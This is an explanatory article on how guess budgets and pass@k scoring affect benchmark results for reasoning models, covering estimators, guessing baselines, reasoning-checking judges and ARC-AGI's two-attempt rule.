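# Benchmarks with a Limited Number of Guesses: What Success Rates Show About Reasoning Models

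## Attempts, wrong guesses and success rates: the basic quantities

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a checker, such as a test suite, an answer key or another model, that decides whether each answer is right. The main result is usually the share of tasks the model solved. Many benchmarks allow more than one answer per task. The puzzle test ARC-AGI accepts two answers per grid, the word game Connections ends at the fourth mistake, and the International Olympiad in Informatics accepts up to 50 programs per problem. An attempt is one answer submitted for checking, and the guess budget is the number of attempts (or of wrong attempts) a model may use before the task counts as failed. Guess budgets matter a good deal for reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate working before they answer, because testers often compare these models using scores obtained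 with different budgets.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, the task of writing a Python function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. A single answer had a 17% chance of passing the tests. With two guesses, Codex fails only if both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69, so it succeeds 31% of the time. With ten guesses, the same model has about a 0.16 chance of missing every time, so its success rate is 84%.

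The same paper gives the chance of success with one answer for an easier task and a harder one. The other values in the table are calculated from these by the same multiplication.

| Task | 1 guess | 2 guesses | 10 guesses | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 31% | 84% | over 99.9% |
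| Undo a cyclic scrambling of a text | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |

Allowing ten guesses instead of one adds 67 points on the middle task, but only 4 on the hard one and about 10 on the easy one, where there was little left to gain.

### Samples, attempts, tokens and money

A guess budget limits the number of attempts a model gets. The same test may also limit the samples the model generates, the tokens (short chunks of text) it reads and writes, and the money spent on the run. These limits are easy to confuse, partly because the terms for them aren't standardized.

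A sample is one answer the model generates, whether or not anyone submits it as an attempt. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the 164 hand-written Python problems in HumanEval with one sample per problem. Chen and colleagues then generated 100 samples per problem. When they submitted only the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score rose to 44.5%. When they ran the tests on all 100 samples and counted a problem as solved if any passed, it rose to 77.5%. Both of the higher scores used 100 samples per problem, but the first used one attempt and the second used 100. The 33-point difference comes from selecting answers with the tests instead of the model's probabilities.

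Some sources use "sample" differently. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, "sample" and "attempt" both mean one complete run of a task. Nine models made 10 attempts at each of 71 security tasks, for a total of 6,390 samples.

A token limit is separate from a limit on guesses. *Setting Limits*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, lists independent settings for tokens, model calls, messages, time and cost. A run that reaches one of these limits stops early and still gets a mark, nearly always "incorrect", even if the model never submitted a wrong answer. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), the top-ranked model changed with the token budget on all three benchmarks, although not every change was statistically significant, and some may reflect answers that were cut off rather than differences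 in reasoning.

Calculating cost from token counts requires a price per token, which differs by model. The original version of CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, capped spending at $4 per task. The version in Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks for Inspect, has no cost cap but suggests a token limit for users who want a cap.

Mixing up these settings changes what a benchmark measures. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* records a correction of this kind from May 2026. The benchmark sets a maximum number of turns, or cycles of action, for each challenge to limit how long the agent can work, but the code had been using that number to limit how many answers the agent could submit.

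### Does the third wrong guess end the task, or the fourth?

"Three wrong guesses allowed" can mean that the model may submit three answers and fails if the third is wrong, or that it may make three mistakes and fails on the fourth.

This ambiguity appears in benchmarks in use. InterCode is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string called the flag. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* describes its main limit as "the number of incorrect submissions to allow before ending" the challenge, with a default of three. The setting is passed to Inspect's standard agent, and UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that the agent treats the number as the total number of attempts. The third wrong flag therefore ends the challenge, though many readers would take the description to mean that a model can be wrong three times and carry on. The reference page for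 the same software, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, describes the option as a way to enable "additional submissions" after a wrong one and notes that the default permits none, but the default value is 1 because the count includes the first submission.

For a model with a 0.25 chance of success on each attempt, three independent attempts give a success rate of 57.8% and four give 68.4%. That gap of 10.5 points is the largest error that confusing three independent attempts with four can produce. The fourth attempt only helps if the first three fail, so it adds p(1−p)³ to the success rate, where p is the chance of success on each attempt, and this expression peaks at p = 0.25. The error can be larger with smaller budgets, and confusing one attempt with two can change the score on a task by as much as 25 points, at p = 0.5. It is safest to state which wrong guess ends the task, as in "fails at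 the third".

A limit other than the guess budget can also end a run. InterCode stops a conversation after 50 messages by default, so a model can fail without using any of its three attempts.

### Independent attempts and attempts after feedback

Multiplying 0.83 by 0.83 assumed that the second guess had the same chance as the first, regardless of the first guess's result. That is reasonable when every attempt starts from the same prompt without access to earlier answers, as the Codex samples did.

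When the tester allows Inspect's standard agent more than one attempt, a checker marks each answer, and after a wrong one the model tries again in the same conversation. The model gets correctness feedback, which tells it only that the answer was wrong, unless the tester adds a hint. UK AISI argues that this often matches real work well, since an engineer may try several times to fix a bug, with tests showing whether each attempt succeeded.

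Feedback can make later attempts better. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to four equally likely answers, one of which is correct. If it picks at random each time, it succeeds within four attempts with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, because it may repeat a wrong answer. If it uses feedback to rule out each wrong answer, it is certain to succeed by the fourth attempt. Attempts can also depend on each other without feedback, since a model that writes four different answers at once gets the same benefit.

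Later attempts can also be worse than the first. A wrong answer is some evidence that the model misread the task, and within one conversation the misreading is likely to persist. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt is right, p₂ the chance that the second is right given that the first was wrong, and so on. The chance of success within k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

This reduces to the simple formula behind most published scores only when all the p's are equal. A success rate from three attempts with feedback and one from three fresh attempts therefore measure different things, even though both might be labeled "three attempts".

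A fresh attempt takes little time and compute when the model only has to write a short function. It takes much more for an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that one agent run may involve dozens of tool calls, and that the tester has to reset any changes to the environment before the next run.

### From one task to a whole benchmark

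With independent attempts the formula for a single task takes three steps. One attempt is wrong with probability 1 − p. All k attempts are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At least one is right, then, with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In a benchmark, p differs from task to task, and pass@k is the average of this expression over the tasks. Chen and colleagues made pass@k standard for code. They credit a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues with the idea of counting a problem as solved when any of k programs passes.

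The formula assumes, as Jeong (2026) states in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, that attempts at a given task are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the checker makes no mistakes. Checker mistakes matter more as k grows. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred, a model that cannot solve a task would get credit for it 1% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred.

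A single success is enough for pass@k, and this is a choice about reporting as much as about testing. The authors of 3CB ran each task ten times and counted it as solved if any run found the flag. Inspect by default reports the mean of repeated runs instead, so a task with two successes in ten runs would count as 0.2 under one rule and as 1 under the other. (The measure pass^k is stricter than both and requires every one of k attempts to be right.)

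### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

A tester doesn't know p in advance, but can draw n independent samples on a task, mark them all, and count the number c that are right. The crudest way to estimate pass@k is to draw exactly k samples and record whether any of them passed. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy, since each task contributes only a yes or a no.

Chen and colleagues drew more samples than they needed, 200 per task for values of k up to 100, and used all of them. Their method asks how often a random selection of k from the n samples would contain no right answer. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(n, k) possible selections, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of wrong answers. The estimate for the task is

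1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the average over tasks estimates pass@k. Take n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three samples, and C(8, 3) = 56 ways to choose three wrong ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533.

Substituting c/n = 0.2 for p gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, but this plug-in estimate is too low on average. It amounts to returning each sample to the pile after drawing it, so the same wrong answer can count two or three times. Suppose the true p is 0.2, so the true chance of success in three attempts is 0.488. If a tester repeats the ten-sample experiment many times, c will vary. The plug-in value is exact when c is 2, but the errors in the other cases do not cancel. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p grows, so a count below 2 lowers the estimate more than a count equally far above 2 raises it. The plug-in values average 0.451, while the values from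 the counting formula average 0.488, the true value, so the counting formula is an unbiased estimator.

The bias of the plug-in method shrinks with more samples, so a model can look better merely because someone sampled it more. In the same example, the method averages 0.469 with 20 samples and 0.486 with 200. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the evaluation of the code model StarCoder used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a paid interface. This difference does no systematic harm at k = 1, where both methods reduce to c/n and using fewer samples only adds noise, but the choice of method matters at larger k. Current tools have mostly settled on the unbiased estimator. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions*, for example, uses it for scoring and keeps the plug-in version only for comparison.

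An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate for a single task. If fewer than k of the samples are wrong, every selection of k includes a right one, so the estimate is exactly 1. In Microsoft's example, three of five runs succeed and k = 5, which gives an estimate of 1, but another five runs could all fail. A task with no successes gets an estimate of 0 for every k. On the Codex task with p = 0.005, ten samples would contain no right answer 95% of the time, although a hundred attempts would include at least one 39% of the time.

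The counting formula also requires n to be at least k, so estimating success rates for a larger k means extrapolating, which has had mixed results. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared predictions with a reference of 10,000 samples per problem. A common curve-fitting method predicted success rates above 100%, and an earlier method based on fitting a distribution consistently gave values that were too low at large k. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues try to reduce the number of samples needed by pooling information across tasks.

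The formula applies only when n counts attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe an error in which n is instead the number of unit tests run on a single program, and c the number it passes. In their example, one program passes 4 of 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. At k = 5 the formula returns 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second, though neither program solves its task. Both pass 40% of their tests, so the scores differ only because the test suites have different lengths. Tests of one program are parts of one attempt, so their results don't show what a second attempt would produce.

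### When the budget changes the ranking

Models with the same average success rate on one attempt can score differently when allowed more. A coin-flip model, with p = 0.5 on every task, and an all-or-nothing model, with p = 1 on half of the tasks and p = 0 on the rest, both score 50% with one attempt. With three attempts, the coin-flip model scores 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, while the all-or-nothing model still scores 50% because extra attempts don't help on tasks where p = 0.

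A benchmark's one-attempt average is therefore not enough to calculate pass@k. Putting 50% into the formula gives 87.5% for both models, which is right for one and far too high for the other. Real models fall between these two cases. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. If every problem had been equally hard for it, a hundred samples per problem would have solved practically all of them, but they solved 70.2%.

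The order changes in the next pair of models. A narrow model has p = 0.9 on 60% of tasks and p = 0 on the rest, while a broad model has p = 0.3 on every task.

| Guess budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 54% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| Broad model | 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% |

The narrow model is well ahead on one attempt but behind from the third attempt onward. It has a chance of solving only 60% of the tasks, so its score cannot exceed 60%, and it almost reaches that by the second attempt. Which model is better therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed.

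Such reversals can happen only if each option has a higher p than the other on some of the tasks. Jeong proves that if one option's p is at least as high as the other's on every task, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. Jeong's options are temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, but the proof also holds for two models because it uses only the fact that 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises with p. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, so the fairest settings for a model depend on the number of attempts.

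Published results also contain reversals, though less clearly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collects HumanEval scores for older models. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 leads Meta's Code-LLaMA-Python-13B by 47.0% to 43.3% at k = 1 but trails it by 92.1% to 94.1% at k = 100. The two-point difference at k = 100 is only about three of the 164 problems, and the figures come from different papers, so this reversal may not be real. The difference at k = 100 is larger between OpenAI's code-cushman-001 and Meta's Code-LLaMA-7B, which tie at 33.5% at k = 1 and score 77.4% and 85.9% at k = 100.

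Two recent papers from one research group show a larger swing. Both tested the same small models on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base leads Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 55.8% to 49.2% with 8 attempts. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base trails by 62.7% to 69.8% with 32 attempts. Different sampling settings could account for part of this. Le, Nguyen and colleagues recommend values of k between 2 and 32, on the grounds that very large budgets reward lucky guesses and blur the differences between models. Both 8 and 32 fall within that range.

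## When the answer can be guessed without reasoning

Pythia-160M, a very small language model from 2023, solves 0.27% of the competition mathematics problems in the MATH benchmark when it gets one attempt at each. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it reaches 57%. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) quote these results from an earlier paper and ask how much of the increase is luck. If many of the answers in a benchmark are small whole numbers, a model that produces thousands of them will often produce the right one without solving the problem. Yona and colleagues measure this effect with a guessing baseline, the score of a procedure that makes the same number of attempts without reasoning about the question.

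### A list of common answers

The baseline starts from the benchmark's training set, a separate batch of problems with published answers. Yona and colleagues counted how often each answer occurs there and sorted the answers by frequency. The first k answers on the list serve as the k attempts at every test question. For MATH, the list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, and 85% of the first hundred entries are whole numbers. Counting up from 1, without using the training set, does about as well as the list for roughly the first hundred guesses.

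The comparison on MATH used 128 test problems, three model families (Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia) and up to 1,000 attempts per problem. With 1,000 guesses, the list contained the right answer to 73% of the problems, well above what Pythia-160M achieved with ten times as many attempts. All eight Pythia models scored below the list, including one 75 times the size of Pythia-160M.

To show how much a model adds to guessing, Yona and colleagues rescale its score:

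(model's pass@k − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model scores 0 if it only matches the list, 1 if it solves every problem, and below 0 if it does worse than the list. The stronger models do more than guess. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, for example, solved 97% of the problems with 1,000 attempts, which rescales to 0.24 / 0.27, or 0.89.

However, they may not need 1,000 samples to do it. In a mixed strategy, the first 1, 5 or 10 attempts come from the model and the rest from the list. The table gives the results with ten model samples.

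| Model on MATH | Guess budget | All attempts from the model | Ten from the model, the rest from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 100 | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

The table supports a weaker claim than Yona and colleagues' conclusion that models either "know" an answer or can do little better than informed guessing. At 1,000 attempts, real sampling still solves eight or nine more of the 128 problems than the mixed strategy (6 or 7 percentage points), and it leaves the larger model with a third as many unsolved. Similar totals also don't show that the model's late successes were guesses, because the list and the model may be solving different problems.

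Guessing did better on the second dataset, EntityQuestions, which consists of factual questions about people, places and works. Here the list contained only answers to the same type of question. With enough attempts, the list beat all four models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the mixed strategy beat both the list and the models. The result depended heavily on the type of question. The list beat Gemini Flash on the type with the fewest distinct answers in the training set (52), but sampling from the model did better on the type with the most (9,608).

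### Repeats and elimination

The list has an advantage that has nothing to do with knowledge, since it never submits the same answer twice. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers and a guesser makes k attempts. If the guesser may repeat itself, the earlier formula for independent attempts applies with p = 1/m, and the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ.

A model that guesses at random among m options, without repeating a guess, has a k/m chance of finding the correct answer within k guesses, up to a maximum of 1. With four options and three guesses, the chance is 75%, compared with 58% if guesses can repeat. A model that scores 80% on such questions after being told which answers were wrong has therefore covered only a fifth of the distance from chance (75%) to a perfect score.

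The two formulas give almost the same result when k is small compared with m. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which many testers use for reasoning models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 64 attempts at a problem, a random guesser has a 6.2% chance of finding the answer if guesses can repeat and a 6.4% chance if they can't. With 1,024 attempts, the chance is 64% with repeats and 100% without, so a program that counts from 0 to 999 gets a perfect score.

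This is an instance of a general problem with large budgets. In *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out that as k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success. For random guessing on a multiple-choice test, that share is 100%. Their alternative, Cover@τ, counts only the tasks on which the probability of success per attempt is at least τ. At τ = 0.5, random guessing among four options scores zero, regardless of the number of attempts.

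The models in *Keep Guessing?* came out before reasoning models were common. More recent work measures how often reasoning models repeat their mistakes, which would affect how they compare with a list. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, with reasoning mode on and then off, and drew eight samples per problem to measure the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. For the smaller model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, switching reasoning on raised that chance from 65% to 77%. It would be one third if wrong answers were spread evenly at random among the three wrong options.

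Reasoning raised the chance of repeating the same wrong answer in all ten comparisons. The models also got fewer problems wrong with reasoning, so the two modes failed on different sets of problems, but the effect remained in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems both modes got wrong. A reasoning model that gets three fresh attempts without feedback will therefore often submit the same wrong option again, and its score will gain less from the extra attempts than a guesser's would. If the model is told that its answer was wrong, it can rule out that option and try another.

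### Several steps with one allowance of mistakes

Some tasks set one limit on mistakes across several steps, as Connections does with its limit of four. Anand, Wang and Du (2026) calculate in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, a paper on tasks in which an agent carries out a series of operations with a tool, the chance of completing such a task by guessing. Each of N steps has b options, one of which is correct. After a wrong choice the agent stays at the same step, and it fails the task if it makes more than R errors in total.

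Take two steps with four options each and three errors allowed. A guesser that may repeat itself finishes with exactly r errors if it makes r wrong guesses and two right ones. The last guess has to be right, which leaves r + 1 places for the other right guess, so the probability is (r + 1) × (1/4)² × (3/4)ʳ. Adding this up for r = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 37%. In general, with p = 1/b, the chance is the sum over r from 0 to R of

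C(N + r − 1, r) · pᴺ · (1 − p)ʳ.

A guesser that eliminates wrong options makes 0, 1, 2 or 3 errors at each step, all equally likely. Two steps have 16 equally likely combinations, and 10 of them add up to three errors or fewer, so the chance of success is 62.5%. For N steps with b options each and at most R errors allowed, the chance is the number of combinations of N numbers from 0 to b − 1 that add up to at most R, divided by bᴺ.

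With one step instead of two, the chances would be 68% and 100%, as in the earlier example with four possible answers. (Three guesses at one step correspond to R = 2, because R counts errors.)

Adding steps quickly lowers the chance of finishing a task by guessing, unless the number of errors allowed also rises. Anand and colleagues ran simple guessing programs on eight-step tasks, half with four options per step and half with eight. With eight errors allowed, the program that eliminated wrong options finished 6.5% of the tasks, and the one that could repeat wrong guesses finished 1.3%. With 56 errors allowed, the first program finished every task, because eliminating wrong options limits it to seven errors per step, or 56 over eight steps. The other program finished 79%.

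### Answers that are hard to guess

With k blind guesses per question, a model can correctly answer at most the share of questions whose answers are among the k most common. This limit depends on how concentrated the answers are, so it can be high even when many answers are possible, if most questions share the same few. MATH has no fixed set of answers, but a thousand answers cover almost three quarters of its problems.

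FrontierMath, a 2024 benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, makes answers hard to guess by requiring large numbers or other complicated objects that the solver has to compute and a program can check exactly. If each blind guess has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being right, even a hundred of them add at most 0.01 percentage points to the score.

Testers who already have questions can limit guessing with less work. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a training method for reasoning models, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results because a model can cover a small set of options by sampling many guesses. It keeps AIME, where its maximum of 128 attempts could cover 12.8% of the possible answers. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) instead removed the options from 166 questions in Portuguese school exams. Two native speakers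 checked that each question still made sense without the options and had only one right answer.

A large answer can still be easy to search for if the question lets the solver test candidates. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that gives a 32-digit number, the product of six consecutive primes, and asks for the primes. A blind guess would almost certainly fail, but the model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers near it for primality and multiplied runs of primes until a product matched.

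Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so a match proves the answer is right. The reasoning is sound, and the fault is in the problem, which can be solved in a way its designer did not intend.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In other cases the reasoning is wrong. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions with correct final answers from Pythia-12B, the highest-scoring model that did worse than their list, and found errors in nine. One solution reached the equation 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to be the answer. Ten solutions from a weak model are limited evidence, and Yona and colleagues also mention an earlier check with a contrary result, in which more than 90% of the reasoning was valid in 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct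 to easier school problems.

The method of choosing among samples also affects how often right answers come with flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@N, another name for pass@k, with a method that submits only the sample a second model scores highest. People checked solutions step by step for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misread concepts. On AIME problems, pass@N found many more right answers, but a much larger share of them had flawed reasoning, and its lead shrank when only sound solutions counted. The study did not test models that write long reasoning, so the size of the effect may be different today.

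Ren and colleagues studied newer models, with one attempt per problem. They had eleven models answer hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of three models judged whether each answer had been reached by guessing, search or recall instead of derivation. The panel attributed between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers to these shortcuts, depending on the model. It found shortcuts in 2.2% of all solutions to easy textbook problems and 37.4% of all solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

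Excluding correct answers that relied on shortcuts changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest ordinary accuracy at 48.1%, with Kimi-K3 second at 46.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro fifth at 44.0%. When solutions also had to be free of shortcuts, Kimi-K3 led with 41.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 40.4% and GPT-5.5 had 38.0%.

These figures depend on the panel's accuracy. On 300 solutions that experts had labeled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But about a third of the labeled solutions were shortcuts. At the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if shortcuts made up less than about 30% of solutions. The panel flagged seven of the eleven models less often than that, so the rates for those seven models could be too high.

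A second experiment gives these findings some support. Ren and colleagues told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. With the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from answers the panel had already counted as shortcuts, though the same panel also judged the new answers.

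### Counting an answer only if its reasoning passes

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It adds to pass@k a check of the chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes before its answer. The formula stays the same, but c, the number of right answers among the n samples, now includes only those with reasoning that a judge model accepts. In the earlier example with ten samples, two of them right, pass@3 was 0.533. If the judge rejects the reasoning in one of the two, CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − C(9, 3) / C(10, 3) = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30.

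Rewarding a model for correct final answers raises its score on one attempt, but the base model often catches up when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that this training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. To test this, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version of it, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On pass@K, the base model caught up and sometimes moved ahead. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts.

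Even without a judge, there is reason to distrust the pass@K result, because 1,024 attempts are enough to submit every possible AIME answer. The CoT-Pass@K result, however, depends entirely on the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues had it assess each solution several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand, and they acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

Taşaltı and colleagues tested how well such judges notice errors. They edited 720 correct solutions in several ways and had them judged by three models, including the one Wen and colleagues had used. The table shows how often each judge accepted the reasoning.

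| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Judge used by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution, final answer right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges reacted to a wrong final answer, but less when the rest of the solution agreed with it, so they seem mainly to check whether the reasoning and the answer match. This is a serious weakness for CoT-Pass@K because it counts only solutions with correct answers.

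With current models, the metric also adds little to pass@k. At 64 attempts, the average gap between the two was 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 for newer ones. The smaller gap could mean that the newer models reason better or that the judge misses their mistakes, and the score alone doesn't show which. The judges can find some mistakes, since Qwen3.6 accepted the reasoning behind 62% of the older models' correct answers and 95% of the newer models'. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't test any lab's top-tier models as judges, and the newer models whose solutions they scored had at most 9 billion parameters.

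A judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions and the type of error. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges accepted 78% to 99% of solutions that were missing a required calculation. But they were asked whether the answer followed, and a reader can often fill in a missing step. The largest judge flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a missing step and 2% of intact ones.

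Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a metric publish how its judge responds to solutions that contain deliberate errors but have correct final answers. They also recommend reporting the score next to ordinary pass@k and at more than one token budget. The budget matters because a judge that runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict cannot approve a solution. One of their judges, Gemma 4, ran out of tokens on 33% to 54% of its assessments of Qwen3.5 solutions to competition problems, so some sound reasoning may not have received credit.

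## ARC-AGI: two attempts per puzzle

ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a benchmark of grid puzzles whose answers are nearly impossible to guess blindly. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, called the test input. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which colored rectangles with holes form a key, and each shape takes the color of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Even a 10-by-10 answer grid in ten colors can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. A model nevertheless gets two attempts at each test input.

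François Chollet published the benchmark in 2019 and allowed three attempts per test input, as did the first public contest in 2020. The 2024 contest and every one since have allowed two. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, ran that year's contest. The winning score rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024. Because entrants in 2024 had one fewer attempt per input, the real improvement was somewhat larger than these figures suggest.

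### Two grids for each test input

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* currently requires a program to predict exactly two output grids for every test input. The program gets credit if either grid matches the correct one in every cell. It submits both grids together, so it gets no feedback on whether one is correct before submitting the other.

About a third of the tasks that ARC Prize tested on people had more than one test input. Published scores suggest that such tasks can earn partial credit. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which covers 120 tasks. That works out to 104⅔ tasks, which would be impossible if each task scored either 0 or 1.

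The limit of two applies only to submitted grids. A program can first generate as many candidates as its time and hardware allow, and it can reject many of them without using an attempt, because any rule that fails on an example pair is wrong. In Frieder's system, several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and a further step then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a refinement loop from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task, with the same limit of two attempts.

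### Ambiguity and ordinary error

ARC Prize (2025) gave two reasons for allowing a second attempt when it launched ARC-AGI-2. Some tasks are ambiguous by design and need two guesses, and the extra guess guards against accidental ambiguity and mistakes in the data.

Suppose the examples fit two rules equally well, but the answer key accepts the output of only one. A solver that sees both rules has a 50% chance of success with one guess and a 100% chance with two, if it submits one grid for each rule. Now suppose a task has only one sensible rule, but a model makes a slip half the time. Two independent guesses raise its chance of success from 50% to 75%. The second guess raises the score in both cases, so we can't tell from the score alone whether it helped with an ambiguous task or made up for a slip.

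When a solver succeeds on the second guess, the wrong first grid can help show whether the task was ambiguous or the solver made an ordinary error. If the grid follows from a rule that reproduces every example, the task may be ambiguous. If the rule fails on an example, or the solver misapplied the right rule, the second guess made up for an error. This check requires some judgment, because anyone can contrive an odd rule that fits three examples. Several people independently producing the same wrong grid would be stronger evidence of ambiguity.

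A second guess only partly protects against flawed tasks. It helps when a faulty example makes two rules look plausible, but does little when the answer key is wrong, since the solver would have to reproduce the mistake. Chollet and colleagues corrected small errors in the examples of a handful of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which people had solved anyway. For deliberately ambiguous tasks, ARC Prize could accept either output and allow one attempt. Allowing two attempts on every task also gives solvers a second chance when they make a mistake on an unambiguous one.

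ARC Prize's headline scores don't separate tasks solved on the first attempt from those solved only on the second. Anyone could count the second-attempt solutions on the public tasks, for which ARC Prize publishes the models' outputs. For the hidden tasks, the two-attempt score limits what the one-attempt score could be, if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A model that scores 60% with two attempts would then score between 37% (if every task is equally hard for it) and 60% (if it always solves the same tasks) with one. For the 95.8% that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached in November 2026, the range is 80% to 95.8%, so the second attempt could account for anywhere from none to 16 points of that score.

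### How people did on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who worked individually on computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. On average, nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). According to Chollet and colleagues' report, a task stayed in the benchmark only if at least two people had each solved at least one of its test inputs within two attempts.

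The average human score depends on which results it includes. ARC Prize's launch announcement gives 60% for the semi-private set, the hidden tasks used for its leaderboard. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of all the test inputs they tried, including those from tasks that ARC Prize later rejected. For the tasks it kept, the figure was 66% by test input and 75% by task. These higher figures are probably due to the public training set, where ARC Prize put tasks that most people solved easily.

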